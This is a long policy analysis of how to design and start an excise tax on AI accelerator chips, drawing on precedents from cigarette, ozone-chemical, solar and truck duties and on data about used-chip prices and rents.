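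Quotas suit cigarettes better than accelerators because cigarette sales are fairly steady. If chip sales double every year, deliveries from April to June will be 19% higher than those from January to March without any stockpiling. A quota set 10% above the previous quarter would block ordinary growth and leave paid-for data centres waiting for chips. To allow for that growth, officials would have to guess its size, and a guess 10% too high would leave room for the whole rush in the middle forecast. They would also find it harder to notice a cap that was too high than one that was too low, because only the low cap would cause queues at sellers' warehouses.

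The United States tried a different way to limit stockpiling of solar panels, by setting a deadline for using them. In June 2022 President Biden waived certain duties for two years on panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Three commenters on the draft rule warned that firms would stockpile. In response, the Commerce Department's *Procedures Covering Suspension of Liquidation, Duties and Estimated Duties* (2022) required firms to use or install the panels within 180 days of the end of the waiver. The waiver ended on 6 June 2024, so the deadline was 3 December.

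In *Utilization Requirements for Solar Cells and Modules*, US Customs and Border Protection warned importers that a panel did not count as used if it was stored or temporarily installed at a warehouse, or if they had resold, exported or destroyed it. Even so, analysts estimated that 30 to 40 gigawatts of panels, at least two thirds of the country's annual need, were still unused at the deadline, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Millions of stockpiled solar panels in US face new tariff bill* (2024). The importers faced duties of 30% to more than 230%, including on panels that had since passed through several other owners.

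The installation rule plainly did not prevent stockpiling. It might have made stockpilers pay, but in August 2025 the US Court of International Trade held in *Auxin Solar, Inc. v. United States* (2025) that the duty waiver itself was unlawful. Duties might therefore also be due on panels already installed on roofs and in solar farms. The investment bank Jefferies put the possible duties at $54 billion to $67 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Court Rules Biden-Era Solar Tariff Moratorium Invalid* (2025). The government dropped its appeal in February 2026, but private companies have continued theirs, and as of September nobody had to pay until the case ended. The law firm K&L Gates expects importers, developers, contractors and lenders to fight over who pays, according to its *Retroactive Solar Duty Exposure Remains Unresolved as Federal Circuit Appeal Proceeds* (2026).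 A chip excise could avoid this problem by putting every exemption in the statute, so that none depends on emergency powers.

A 180-day installation limit would also be too long for the example tax. Buyers have no reason to store a chip for more than 3.4 months, so they would install their chips well within the limit and owe nothing. In the high forecast, where buyers bring forward two months of purchases, a 30-day limit would make about half of the 200,000 chips taxable. In the middle forecast it would make very few taxable, because sellers could bring forward only 60,000 chips and the buyers willing to pay most for them would be those who could use them in July. The tax would fall mostly on firms like Amazon, which stores racks because it lacks electricity.

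### Three ways to start the example tax

Suppose the announcement on 1 January is a bill that everyone expects to pass, and that it becomes law at the end of June. The country still buys 100,000 chips a month, and sellers can deliver 60,000 extra before July. Three versions of the bill all tax chips on delivery:

- The backdated version taxes every delivery from 1 January.
- The plain version taxes every delivery from 1 July.
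- The contract version also starts on 1 July but exempts chips due by the end of September under contracts signed before 1 January. Those contracts cover 80% of the chips due in that period, which is an assumption but a plausible one for a sold-out market.

The table counts untaxed chips from the announcement onwards, together with any that buyers rushed to get in December.

| Version | Planned deliveries, January–June | Brought forward | Exempt after 1 July | Total untaxed | Tax not collected |
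|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | $40 million |
| Plain | 600,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 660,000 | $2.64 billion |
| Contract | 600,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 | 880,000 | $3.52 billion |

The figure of 10,000 chips in the first row is based on the assumptions that rumours reached buyers a month before the bill did and that sellers managed 10% more deliveries in December. In the third row, buyers with exempt contracts have no reason to hurry. If the others, like the truck operators of 2006, want to make two months of purchases early, they will bring forward purchases of 40,000 chips.

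The contract exemption therefore shrinks the rush but loses far more revenue than it saves. Counting only the tax's first year, the plain version loses $240 million in the middle forecast, while the contract version loses $1.12 billion, or 23% of the expected $4.8 billion. Extending the exemption to any order signed by 30 June, with no limit on delivery dates, could put all $4.8 billion at risk.

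The backdated version collects far more than the others, but $2.4 billion of that depends on a court agreeing that Congress can backdate a new tax. If the court disagreed, the Treasury would have to refund that money, and about as many chips would escape the tax as under the plain version.

The plain version is the safest choice for a new American excise, with a right for sellers to add the tax to prices already agreed. Britain could reasonably start sooner, because it has a tradition of charging duties from the day the Commons agrees to them. Under the plain version, most of the 60,000 chips brought forward would still be in storage on 1 July, so a floor stocks tax could apply to them.

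## Taxing inventories held on the start date

A floor stocks tax would apply the same 10% rate to chips still in storage on 1 July as to new ones. Each holder counts its stock as of a fixed hour, works out the new tax minus any tax already paid, files a return and pays by a deadline.

American floor stocks taxes on cigarettes and ozone-depleting chemicals are useful models for the paperwork. But neither tax covered goods that owners kept for their own use, and data-centre companies buy most of their chips for that purpose.

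### The cigarette count of 2009

On 1 April 2009 the federal tax on cigarettes rose from $19.50 to $50.33 per thousand, or from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack. A shop that filled its storeroom in March could have saved 62 cents a pack. But the law, signed on 4 February, also made dealers pay the difference of $30.83 per thousand on any cigarettes they still held for sale on 1 April. The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau's *Increase in Tax Rates on Tobacco Products and Cigarette Papers and Tubes* (2009) sets out the procedure:

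- **Who paid:** manufacturers, importers, wholesalers and retailers, including owners of vending machines.
- **The count:** dealers had to establish what they held at 12:01 a.m. on 1 April. They could count on any day from 26 March to 10 April, or use their books, if their records let them adjust the figure to that hour.
- **Goods in transit:** whoever owned the goods at that moment had to include them.
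- **Goods in bond:** dealers left out untaxed stock in bonded warehouses, which would bear the new rate when it came out.
- **Small holders:** each dealer could subtract a credit of up to $500, enough to cover about 810 packs. Companies under common control shared one credit.
- **Payment and records:** the tax was due by 31 July, and dealers had to keep their records for at least three years. Officials could enter premises, examine stock and take testimony under oath.

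Even dealers who owed nothing had to file a return. An earlier floor stocks tax on cigarettes had excused such dealers from filing, so officials couldn't tell them from dealers who were ignoring the law.

By September 2009 the bureau had collected $1.2 billion from nearly half a million businesses it had never regulated before, according to its *Tobacco Newsletter* (2009). Its annual report for 2010, published with the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax & Trade Bureau* (2010), gives totals of $1.3 billion and about 400,000 new taxpayers.

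The same report says that many wholesalers declared too little of their stock or none of it. Auditors and investigators made more than 250 visits and found an average underpayment of $40,000, equal to the tax on about 65,000 packs. They chose whom to visit partly from intelligence about likely offenders, so a typical dealer probably underpaid by much less. In the second year they identified about $10 million in extra tax, less than 1% of the total collected. But they made too few visits among the 400,000 taxpayers to establish how much tax the bureau missed.

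The floor stocks tax gave shops a reason to reduce their stocks. CStore Decisions (2009), a trade magazine for convenience stores, advised stores to put slow-selling tobacco on sale before 1 April. Smokers who bought it owed no floor stocks tax on it.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals from 1990

Congress had much less time to prevent stockpiling when it taxed refrigerants, solvents and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The tax became law on 19 December 1989 and started on 1 January 1990. Its base rate of $1.37 a pound was about twice the price of the product, according to ILSR, an American group that researches local economies. A 200% tax could make it worthwhile to store goods for years if they keep their value, compared with a few months for a 10% tax.

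The floor stocks tax in section 4682(h) of the Internal Revenue Code, *Definitions and special rules*, applies to chemicals held "for sale or for use in further manufacture" by anyone except their makers or importers, who pay the ordinary excise tax when they sell or use them. The law allows for a new floor stocks tax every 1 January because the rates keep rising. In 1993, for example, the tax on CFC-12, a common refrigerant, rose from $1.67 to $3.35 a pound, so dealers owed $1.68 on each pound in stock. Payment is due by 30 June.

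A Treasury regulation, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 52.4682-4 Floor stocks tax*, exempted holders of small amounts, measured by weight. In 1990 a dealer with 399 pounds of CFC-12 owed nothing, while a dealer with 400 pounds owed tax on all of it, or $548. Dealers below the threshold still had to prepare an inventory and keep it for inspectors, but they did not send it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, the IRS economist Sara Boroshok found that 1,032 businesses reported $47.8 million of floor stocks tax in 1993, about 6% of all the tax on these chemicals.

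The regulation also exempted some altered goods from the floor stocks tax. In 1990, a chemical was exempt if it had been mixed with any other ingredient. From 1991 the added ingredient had to serve the mixture's purpose, and from 1992 adding only a stabiliser was not enough. Chemicals sealed inside a finished product, such as those in a refrigerator's coils, stayed exempt. A chip tax should not copy this last exemption, because buyers could then avoid the tax by storing their chips inside servers.

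### Why a tax on dealers' stock would miss the chips

In the ozone regulation's examples, a grocery chain with refrigerant for its own refrigerators owed no tax, and neither did a bank with chemicals for the fire extinguishers that protected its computers. An air-conditioning repair shop did owe the tax, because its customers ended up with the refrigerant. The 2009 tobacco rule likewise exempted anyone who was not a dealer.

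A hyperscaler is in the same position as the grocery chain, because its cloud customers rent time on a chip but never take the chip away. The words "further manufacture" would not cover its chips either. The regulation excluded chemicals that ran a factory's air conditioning and did not go into the product, and a chip that produces tokens is similarly equipment.

Under the example tax, a floor stocks tax limited to dealers would collect nothing extra, because dealers' unsold chips will be taxed anyway when they reach the firms that will use them. The excise misses only the chips that users received before the start date. The floor stocks tax therefore has to cover chips that firms hold for their own use, which goes further than either American precedent.

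That could cause legal trouble in the United States. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, and a tax on simply owning property is generally a direct tax. A charge on a company's own equipment looks more like a property tax than a charge on a shop's stock does. Congress could reduce the risk by taxing the first use of a chip after 1 July and using the count only to identify which chips are taxable. The ozone tax already applies when a maker or importer uses or sells a chemical.

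### Warehoused, mounted or in service

The law must also distinguish stock from working equipment. A chip delivered before 1 July could count as stock unless its owner had put it into service by then. A chip would be in service once its owner had installed it at a data centre, connected it to the site's permanent power supply and started using it for the work it was bought to do.

| Chip at 12:01 a.m. on 1 July | Tax due | Most useful evidence |
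|---|---|---|
| In a box in the buyer's warehouse | $4,000 | Seller's list of serial numbers; a physical count |
| Mounted in a rack without power | $4,000 | Inspection; the site's electricity meter |
| Switched on only for testing | $4,000 | Power-on log compared with records of jobs |
| Running customers' jobs since 20 June | None | Job and billing records; electricity meter |
| Off for repair after months of work | None | Earlier job records |

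Chips that are mounted but have no power have to count as stock, because mounting a rack costs little compared with the tax. The tax on one of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks would be $288,000. If mounting were enough to exempt chips, buyers would spend June installing racks in buildings without power.

Amazon could fairly object that it stores racks because it lacks electricity and would store them even without a tax. But a tax office can't reliably tell why a firm bought a chip early, and the same chip would have been taxed if it had arrived in July. A reasonable compromise is to exempt chips delivered before the announcement on 1 January, since their owners can't have been responding to it.

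Switching a chip on shouldn't be enough either. Manufacturers often run new servers for a while to find faults before shipping them, so a chip can have hours of use on its log before it reaches the buyer.

### What records could prove a chip's status

Serial numbers are the best starting point for checking inventories. Sellers could give the tax office a list of the chips they delivered to each buyer, and the buyer would have to say where each one was on 1 July. Chips often pass through a server maker on the way, so that firm would have to record which chips went into which machine. Serial numbers prove that a chip exists and who received it, but not whether it was working.

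Power-on logs and job records can show that, but the owner keeps them and could alter them, so inspectors should compare them with records that somebody else holds. A busy accelerator and its share of the server draw more than a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them should add over 10 megawatts to the site's electricity use. Cloud customers' bills are another check, though they don't help with chips that a company uses to train its own models.

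Depreciation records are limited evidence of when a chip started running. American tax law starts depreciation when equipment is ready for use, even if it isn't yet running. It also usually treats equipment as starting work halfway through the year, so a tax return may not distinguish June from July. Financial accounts are more precise, and companies have some reason not to choose too early a date, because depreciation lowers reported profit. But if a company writes off a $40,000 chip evenly over five years, starting two weeks earlier lowers its profit by only about $300 and could avoid $4,000 of tax.

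Published figures can't replace these records. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) reports that The Guardian, using internal documents, put Microsoft's installed accelerators at about 2.2 million in mid-2026. Microsoft rejected the newspaper's estimates as inaccurate. A remark by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, about chips waiting for power is also ambiguous. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* quotes him as saying a company "may actually have" chips in inventory that it can't plug in, while TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports that Microsoft does have them.

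A chip tax would have far fewer taxpayers to check than the tobacco tax did. Inspectors could visit every large owner and sample serial numbers at each site to see whether the owner's return was roughly right.

### The bill for 10,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company received 12,000 accelerators between January and June and put 2,000 of them into service. The other 10,000 are in its warehouse at 12:01 a.m. on 1 July. At an invoice price of $40,000 each, they cost $400 million. No one has paid excise on them, so the company owes 10%, or $40 million. Using the invoice price avoids arguments about how much value the chips have lost since delivery.

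If the government later raised the rate to 15%, the company would subtract the tax it had already paid from the new amount. It would owe another $2,000 on a chip that was still in storage and on which it had paid $4,000.

The inspectors would mainly check the 2,000 chips that the company says were working. If 500 of them were really in storage, it would owe another $2 million.

A credit would suit small owners better than a threshold. With an exemption for owners of eight chips or fewer, buying a ninth would create a bill of $36,000. A credit of $32,000 would cover the tax on eight chips, a common number in one server, and the owner of nine would pay $4,000. Companies under common control should share one credit, as in 2009. The ozone regulation treated subsidiaries with separate employer identification numbers as separate holders, and applying that rule here would let a large company claim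 the credit many times.

Even if the law makes the legal owner of leased chips pay the tax, the firm that operates them should file the return, because it knows where they are. A payment date of 31 October would give firms four months to pay, as in 2009.

### What an early announcement changes

If the government announces the floor stocks tax together with the excise, storing chips no longer saves any tax. The firm that bought in May for September would owe the $4,000 anyway and would have wasted $4,670 in carrying costs.

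Buyers might still stockpile if they thought they could hide the chips. If e is the chance of escaping detection, m is the penalty as a multiple of the unpaid tax, and τ is the tax rate, the expected saving is τ × [e − m(1 − e)] times the chip's price. If a buyer has a 25% chance of escaping and there is no penalty, the expected saving is $1,000, enough to pay for about 26 days of storage. With a penalty of half the unpaid tax, the buyer expects to lose $500 before paying for any storage. A modest penalty would therefore be enough to deter stockpiling if inspectors found most hidden chips.

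The timing of the announcement changes the size of the stockpile and where the revenue comes from. The table uses the middle forecast, in which buyers bring forward purchases of 60,000 chips, and assumes that all are still in storage on 1 July. It also assumes that chips normally wait a month between delivery and first use, so another 100,000 would be waiting on 1 July even if nobody had stockpiled. With six months' warning, owners put 20,000 of those 100,000 into service before the deadline.

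| | No floor stocks tax | Added in the last week of June | Announced on 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought early and stored | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Other chips awaiting installation | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Floor stocks tax | $0 | $640 million | $320 million |
| Extra excise on later purchases | $0 | $0 | $240 million |
| Total gain in revenue | $0 | $640 million | $560 million |

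Announcing the tax late, as a surprise, raises slightly more in this example, but by then buyers have already paid to store 60,000 chips for no benefit. The surprise would also be hard to keep secret, and buyers who suspected it would adjust their plans. Announcing the tax in January prevents most of the waste. In a sold-out market, some firms would still take chips early to be sure of getting them, but they would pay the tax like everyone else.

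Much of the revenue comes from firms that didn't stockpile and whose chips were waiting to be installed. Exempting any chip that enters service within 30 days would spare most of these firms, but in the middle forecast it would also spare most of the stockpilers.

### The rush to install

After the announcement, companies can avoid the tax only by getting chips running before the deadline. Putting a chip into service on 30 June instead of 1 July saves $4,000. The company with 10,000 chips in its warehouse would save $40 million, which could pay for a lot of overtime and perhaps for temporary generators. Requiring a permanent power supply for a chip to count as in service would rule out the generators.

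The rush would mostly involve sites due to open in July or August, because firms with empty, powered racks would be using their chips anyway and six months is too short to put up a new building. Many planned sites may also open late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data-centre projects due in 2026 could face delays.

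If the tax is meant to slow AI, this rush to install chips is worse than stockpiling in one respect, because the chips are in use sooner. The treasury loses revenue only on the chips that owners can power in time. In the table, it loses $80 million on the 20,000 chips installed early.

A company without spare electricity could still unplug old chips in late June and run new ones in their place until the count was over. The law could discourage this by taxing any chip that its owner took out of service again within 90 days, except for repair. The owner would then have to keep the old chips off for three months or find more power. Because the new chips do more work with the same electricity, some owners would make the swap anyway and sell the old ones.

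## Deciding how to treat used, rebuilt and re-imported chips

The example tax collects nothing when owners unplug old chips and sell them second-hand, although it raises second-hand prices. A drafter has to decide whether to leave these sales untaxed. The law also needs rules for old servers fitted with new chips, used chips from abroad and chips that leave the country.

### Who sells used accelerators and who buys them

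According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, hyperscalers replacing old fleets supply most used accelerators. Companies that close AI projects and some Bitcoin miners also sell them. The main buyers are neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that rent out accelerators, followed by universities and smaller businesses. These buyers can't afford new chips, can't wait for them or don't need the latest model.

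Large lots of used chips mostly pass through disposal firms, which collect equipment from data centres, test it and resell it. Single cards are sold on eBay and in online forums. In July 2026 a rental marketplace called Compute Exchange began matching buyers and sellers of used H100s and their predecessor, the A100. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. In October a dealer listed 300 racks holding 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*.

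Some chips on the second-hand market have never been used. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), from a company that values loan collateral, says Blackwell chips began reaching second-hand sellers in early 2026, mainly from cancelled orders and short leases. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) found a Reddit seller offering three unopened H100s in December 2025. A law that exempts "used" chips therefore needs a better test than whether they were bought second-hand.

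Buyers of used equipment get limited protection. IntuitionLabs found that the reseller ServerMonkey gives a one-year warranty on most servers. Another reseller, Alta Technologies, gives 90 days on most listings and offers some customers three years. ServerMonkey's warranty and Alta's three-year warranty don't pass to the next buyer. Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for its data-centre chips. Carmen Li, who runs Compute Exchange, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that three-year-old machines may not perform as specified, so her company gives buyers independent test results.

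Nobody publishes a reliable count of used chip sales. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) estimates the resale value of chips displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion. Even if this reseller's estimate is right, two years of displaced chips are worth less than 4% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Standard Mobile also describes hyperscalers retiring clusters that are barely two years old. This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's finding that AI laboratories were renewing their H100 leases in early 2026 and most cloud providers had no H100s about to become available.

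### What A100s and H100s have sold for

Published resale prices for the same chip in the same month can differ threefold between sources. The table adds one more dealer's figures, from Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*.

| Date | Chip | Price per chip | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | H100 | Up to $50,000 | Peak price during the shortage | Philpot |
| December 2025 | H100, unopened | $18,000 | One seller's asking price | IntuitionLabs |
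| Early 2026 | H100 | $18,750–22,500 | Used eight-chip server, divided by eight | Philpot |
| April 2026 | H100 | $25,000–30,000 | Valuer's range | Barkr |
| July–September 2026 | H100, server version | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange's estimate | IntuitionLabs |
| Late 2025 | A100, 80 GB | $12,000–18,000 | Dealer's range | Introl |
| April 2026 | A100 | $10,000–15,000 | Valuer's range | Barkr |
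| April 2026 | A100 | $2,800–4,500 | Reseller's range | Standard Mobile Company |
| August 2026 | A100 | $2,000–4,000 | eBay prices reported by a Reddit user | IntuitionLabs |
| July–September 2026 | A100, 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | Compute Exchange's estimate | IntuitionLabs |
| October 2026 | A100 | $6,200 | 300-rack listing, divided by 9,600 | Tom's Hardware |

Most of these are asking prices, and sellers may accept less. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives a median asking price of $246,000 for a refurbished server with eight H100s, or $30,750 a chip, and the most expensive listing costs 1.73 times as much as the cheapest. IntuitionLabs could not retrieve eBay's records of completed sales and relied on forum posts for that part of the market.

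The sources' prices also cover different products. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory and comes either as a card that fits an ordinary server or as a module that works only on a special board. One seller's module might go for $2,500 because few people can use it, while another seller listed a 40 GB card at $4,500. A whole server includes processors, memory and storage, and is ready to use. Barkr's early data suggest that eight-chip servers sell about four times faster than single cards.

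Price also depends on where a chip is. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that A100 servers in China tripled in price after the crackdown and fetched up to $82,000. That is about $10,000 a chip if the server holds eight. Barkr finds that price depends most on whether a chip is already running in a data centre with secure power or sitting in a warehouse.

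Several of these sources have commercial interests. Philpot is marketing director at Luxor, which deals in hardware and publishes Hashrate Index, and Barkr sells valuations to lenders. Even SemiAnalysis, which sells price data, says lenders have no good market reference for what a GPU will be worth later. Loans usually cover 70% to 80% of a cluster's value, according to Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*.

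A reasonable working range for the H100 in late 2026 is $22,000 to $27,000. *The market behind AI hardware*, from the trading site Stoa, shows $25,860. For the 80 GB A100, $7,000 to $9,500 seems best, and the same site shows $9,490. Single 40 GB cards from private sellers cost much less.

### Rental prices since 2024

Rents have better data. The contract prices below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and cover the middle half of the market.

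| Period | H100 rent per hour, one-year contract |
|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | $2.50–3.10 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

Barkr reports a much larger fall for chips rented by the hour without a contract, of 60% to 70% from a peak of nearly $8 an hour in early 2024. One-year contracts cover far more of the market, and their prices fell by only about 39% between early 2024 and October 2025, measured at the midpoint of each range. By April 2026 those prices had recovered to within 15% of their early-2024 level.

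Hourly rents also rose. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정 [Jeong], 2026, in Korean) reports that the H100 reached $3.28 an hour in early September, 22% more than a month before. By mid-October, a measure of completed rentals was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two measures cover different providers and dates, so the gap is only a rough guide to how far advertised prices exceed what customers pay.

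A100 rents are less well documented. Li said they rose by 15% to 20% at neoclouds between January and July 2026, in line with other chips. In September one provider, RunPod, charged $1.59 an hour for an A100 and $3.29 for an H100.

### How long an accelerator stays useful

The investor Michael Burry argues that a chip loses its economic value after two or three years, because Nvidia releases a much better one almost every year. Big technology companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports Burry's estimate that this longer schedule will understate the companies' depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

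In *AI Chip Lifespans*, on the CITP Blog, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University explains why the used market might not rescue these companies. The number of buyers for old chips had not grown as fast as Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which had passed $115 billion a year. Each new generation also does more work with the same electricity, so an owner short of power may do better to scrap an old chip than to run it. By 17 December 2025, rents had fallen to $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, which he judged to be little more than the cost of running them.

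On the other side, SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that chips move to easier work as they age, training leading models for two years, answering users' requests for the next two, and then handling jobs that can wait. It predicts that companies will settle on a life of about five years. According to Ma's summary of a note by the research firm Alpine Macro, better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old chips at full capacity.

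Microsoft's cloud service retired its V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after it introduced them, according to Barkr. The T4, released in 2018, still rents for about $0.15 an hour. Both chips have lasted a long time, but they come from years when Nvidia released new generations more slowly and sold far fewer chips.

IntuitionLabs points out that no public source gives an authoritative lifespan for a single GPU, and that the lifespans in company accounts are bookkeeping estimates for whole classes of equipment. The estimates also differ between companies. Microsoft and Alphabet write off servers over six years. Meta moved to 5.5 years in 2025, which added $2.59 billion to its profit for the year, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five. Among cloud companies that specialize in AI, CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius uses four.

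Rents recovered in 2026, which counters Kshirsagar's point about them. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 leases at the rate they had first agreed two or three years earlier, and that some signed for four more years. A chip leased until 2028 will outlast the two or three years Burry gives it.

His point about the number of buyers remains untested. Nvidia's quarterly revenue is now about as large as the annual figure Kshirsagar gave, and most of the chips it is selling won't reach the used market until 2028 or later. The high rents may not last that long. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose, so AI companies are paying more for computing and charging less for the results. Brokers also describe start-ups with more rented servers than they can use, according to The Information's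 *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Five to six years looks right for chips bought up to 2023, but four years is still possible for those bought since.

Resale prices show a similar loss of value. Barkr estimates that a chip loses 30% to 40% of its list price in its first year of use, after which its price holds steady for two to four years. An 80 GB A100 cost $25,000 five years ago and now sells for about $8,250, an average loss of 20% a year. The 25% in the stockpiling forecast is therefore a fair middle value, although the first-year loss could be considerably larger.

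### How a tax on new chips raises the price of old ones

A used chip competes with new ones, so its price depends on what the same work would cost on new hardware. Suppose a new chip costs $40,000 to buy and $10,000 to run, and does 10 units of work over its life. Each unit then costs $5,000. An old chip can do 3 more units and costs $6,000 to run. Those 3 units would cost $15,000 on new hardware, so a buyer will pay up to $9,000 for the old chip.

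The example tax raises the price of the new chip to $44,000 and the cost of a unit to $5,400, so three units cost $16,200 on new hardware. After $6,000 of running costs, the old chip is worth $10,200, which is $1,200 (13%) more than before the tax.

The used chip's price rises by a larger percentage than the tax rate because running costs don't rise. Buying the old chip avoids $1,200 of the tax built into the price of new hardware. That is about 13% of the old chip's $9,000 price, while the $4,000 tax on a new chip is 10% of $40,000. The earlier estimate for the start-up's $20,000 chip in the first example was an increase of $2,000. If that chip costs $10,000 to run, it does 6 units of work and its price rises by $2,400. Whoever owns the chip on 1 July gets the gain, so the tax falls less heavily on firms with large fleets.

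If the chipmaker absorbs half of the tax, a new chip costs $42,000 and the old one's price rises to only $9,600. When chips are as scarce as in late 2026, the price of computing work depends more on how many chips exist than on what a new one costs, so used prices might barely move until supply catches up.

### Old chips that stay in service longer

Higher used prices also keep some chips from being scrapped. Suppose an older chip can do 2 units of work and costs $10,400 to run. Before the tax, the same work costs $10,000 on new hardware, so the owner would lose $400 by keeping the chip and retires it. After the tax, the work costs $10,800 on new hardware, so the owner saves $400 by keeping the chip.

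How long an owner keeps using an old chip depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a unit of computing normally falls by 20% a year, the 8% increase from the tax cancels about four months of that decline, and owners would retire old chips about four months later than planned. In a building with no spare electricity, the owner must also consider what a new chip could earn with the same power. The tax reduces the gain from replacing the chip by $4,000, so it delays replacement there as well.

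The same problem arises with cars. Howard Gruenspecht showed in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982) that stricter emission standards for new cars could increase pollution at first, because they made new cars more expensive and people kept their older, dirtier cars for longer.

In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem used American registration records to measure the effect. A change in gasoline prices changes the value of efficient cars relative to inefficient ones, which affects how many of each are scrapped. They found that a $1 change in the price of a gallon altered the relative number scrapped by 18%. From this they estimated that a 1% rise in a used car's value reduces scrapping by about 0.7%. In their model of fuel-economy standards, 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings were lost because old cars stayed on the road.

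If chip owners responded as car owners do, a 13% rise in used prices would cut retirements by about 9%. With steady sales of 1.2 million chips a year, owners would otherwise retire 1.2 million old chips each year, and the tax would keep about 112,000 of those running. At 3 units each, they would do the work of 34,000 new chips, or nearly 3% of a year's purchases.

But chip sales are growing much faster than car sales did. If they double every year and chips last five years, only 37,500 chips reach retirement in a year when buyers purchase 1.2 million. Even if the tax kept all of them running, they would do less work than 12,000 new chips, or under 1% of the year's purchases. Longer service therefore weakens the tax only slightly for now. The effect would grow if sales levelled off, because the large numbers of chips installed since 2024 would then be reaching retirement.

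The 9% is a rough figure. Car owners scrap a car when a repair costs more than the car is worth, while data centres retire chips mainly to free up power and space. Chips close to retirement also gain more than 13% in value. A chip worth $1,000 before the tax might be worth $1,800 after it, and the car study offers little guidance on a change of that size.

### Taxing the first sale or every sale

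The simplest rule is to tax each chip only once, when a seller first delivers it to a user after 1 July. The tax office deals with chipmakers, importers and large dealers. It also needs a register of the serial numbers of chips on which the tax has been paid, which it could build from the delivery lists used for the floor stocks tax.

The obvious abuse is to pass off an untaxed new chip as a used one. A dealer might hide a few hundred boxed chips from the July count and sell them in October as second-hand. The tax should therefore depend on whether a chip is in the register or was in service in the country before 1 July, not on whether it is sold as used. If neither is true, the seller owes the tax. The same rule would apply to unopened chips from cancelled orders.

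Taxing every sale would also cover the old fleets, but only when their chips are resold. If a chip sold new for $40,000, then for $20,000 and later for $9,000, a 10% tax on every sale would raise $6,900, compared with $4,000 from taxing only the first. The extra revenue would probably be small. On Standard Mobile Company's $4.2 billion, the tax would raise $420 million over two years if every sale still went ahead.

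A tax on resale would stop many used chips from being sold. Suppose an old chip is worth $9,000 to its owner and $9,600 to a start-up. With a $900 tax, the owner would need at least $9,900 to sell, which is more than the start-up would pay, so the chip stays where it is less useful. Hyperscalers could still avoid the tax by moving old chips from training to lighter work inside their own data centres, while smaller firms that buy used chips from them would have to pay it.

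A tax on every sale would also be expensive to enforce and easy to avoid. Anyone selling a card on eBay would become a taxpayer. Owners could avoid the tax by leasing chips instead of selling them, or by putting them in a subsidiary and selling the subsidiary. The tax would also unintentionally hit some deals that are really loans. Amazon's plan to sell $8 billion of chips and lease them back would cost $800 million in tax, although the chips might never move. For the example tax, a single charge on the first delivery is clearly better.

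### When a rebuilt server counts as new

A long-standing US tax on trucks raises the same problem. Section 4051 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 12% excise on the first retail sale of heavy trucks, tractors and trailers. A workshop can rebuild a wrecked truck almost completely, so the law has to define when a rebuilt truck counts as new.

Under Section 4052, repairs and modifications don't create a new, taxable truck if they cost no more than 75% of the retail price of a comparable new one. This rule doesn't apply if the vehicle wasn't taxable when new but would be after the changes. Otherwise, a dealer could avoid the tax by buying a light, untaxed truck and converting it into a heavy one.

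The 75% test would fail badly for AI servers. Hashrate Index lists a new server with eight H100s at a median of $324,438 and a new board with all eight chips at $179,000. An owner could therefore put that board into an old server for 55% of the price of a new one. The truck rule would count this as a repair, so the $17,900 tax on the eight new accelerators would not be due. The owner could spend another $64,000 on labour, memory and storage before reaching the limit.

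The test also depends on finding a "comparable" new server. Asking prices for one with eight B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, run from $399,999 to $682,000. The limit for repairs could therefore be anywhere from $300,000 to about $511,000, and a rebuilder would choose the most expensive comparison. To stay under the limit, it could also buy parts cheaply from a sister company or spread one rebuild over several invoices. Truck builders have tested the rule by fitting used engines into new cabs and frames and calling the result a repaired truck, and the IRS has fought them over it.

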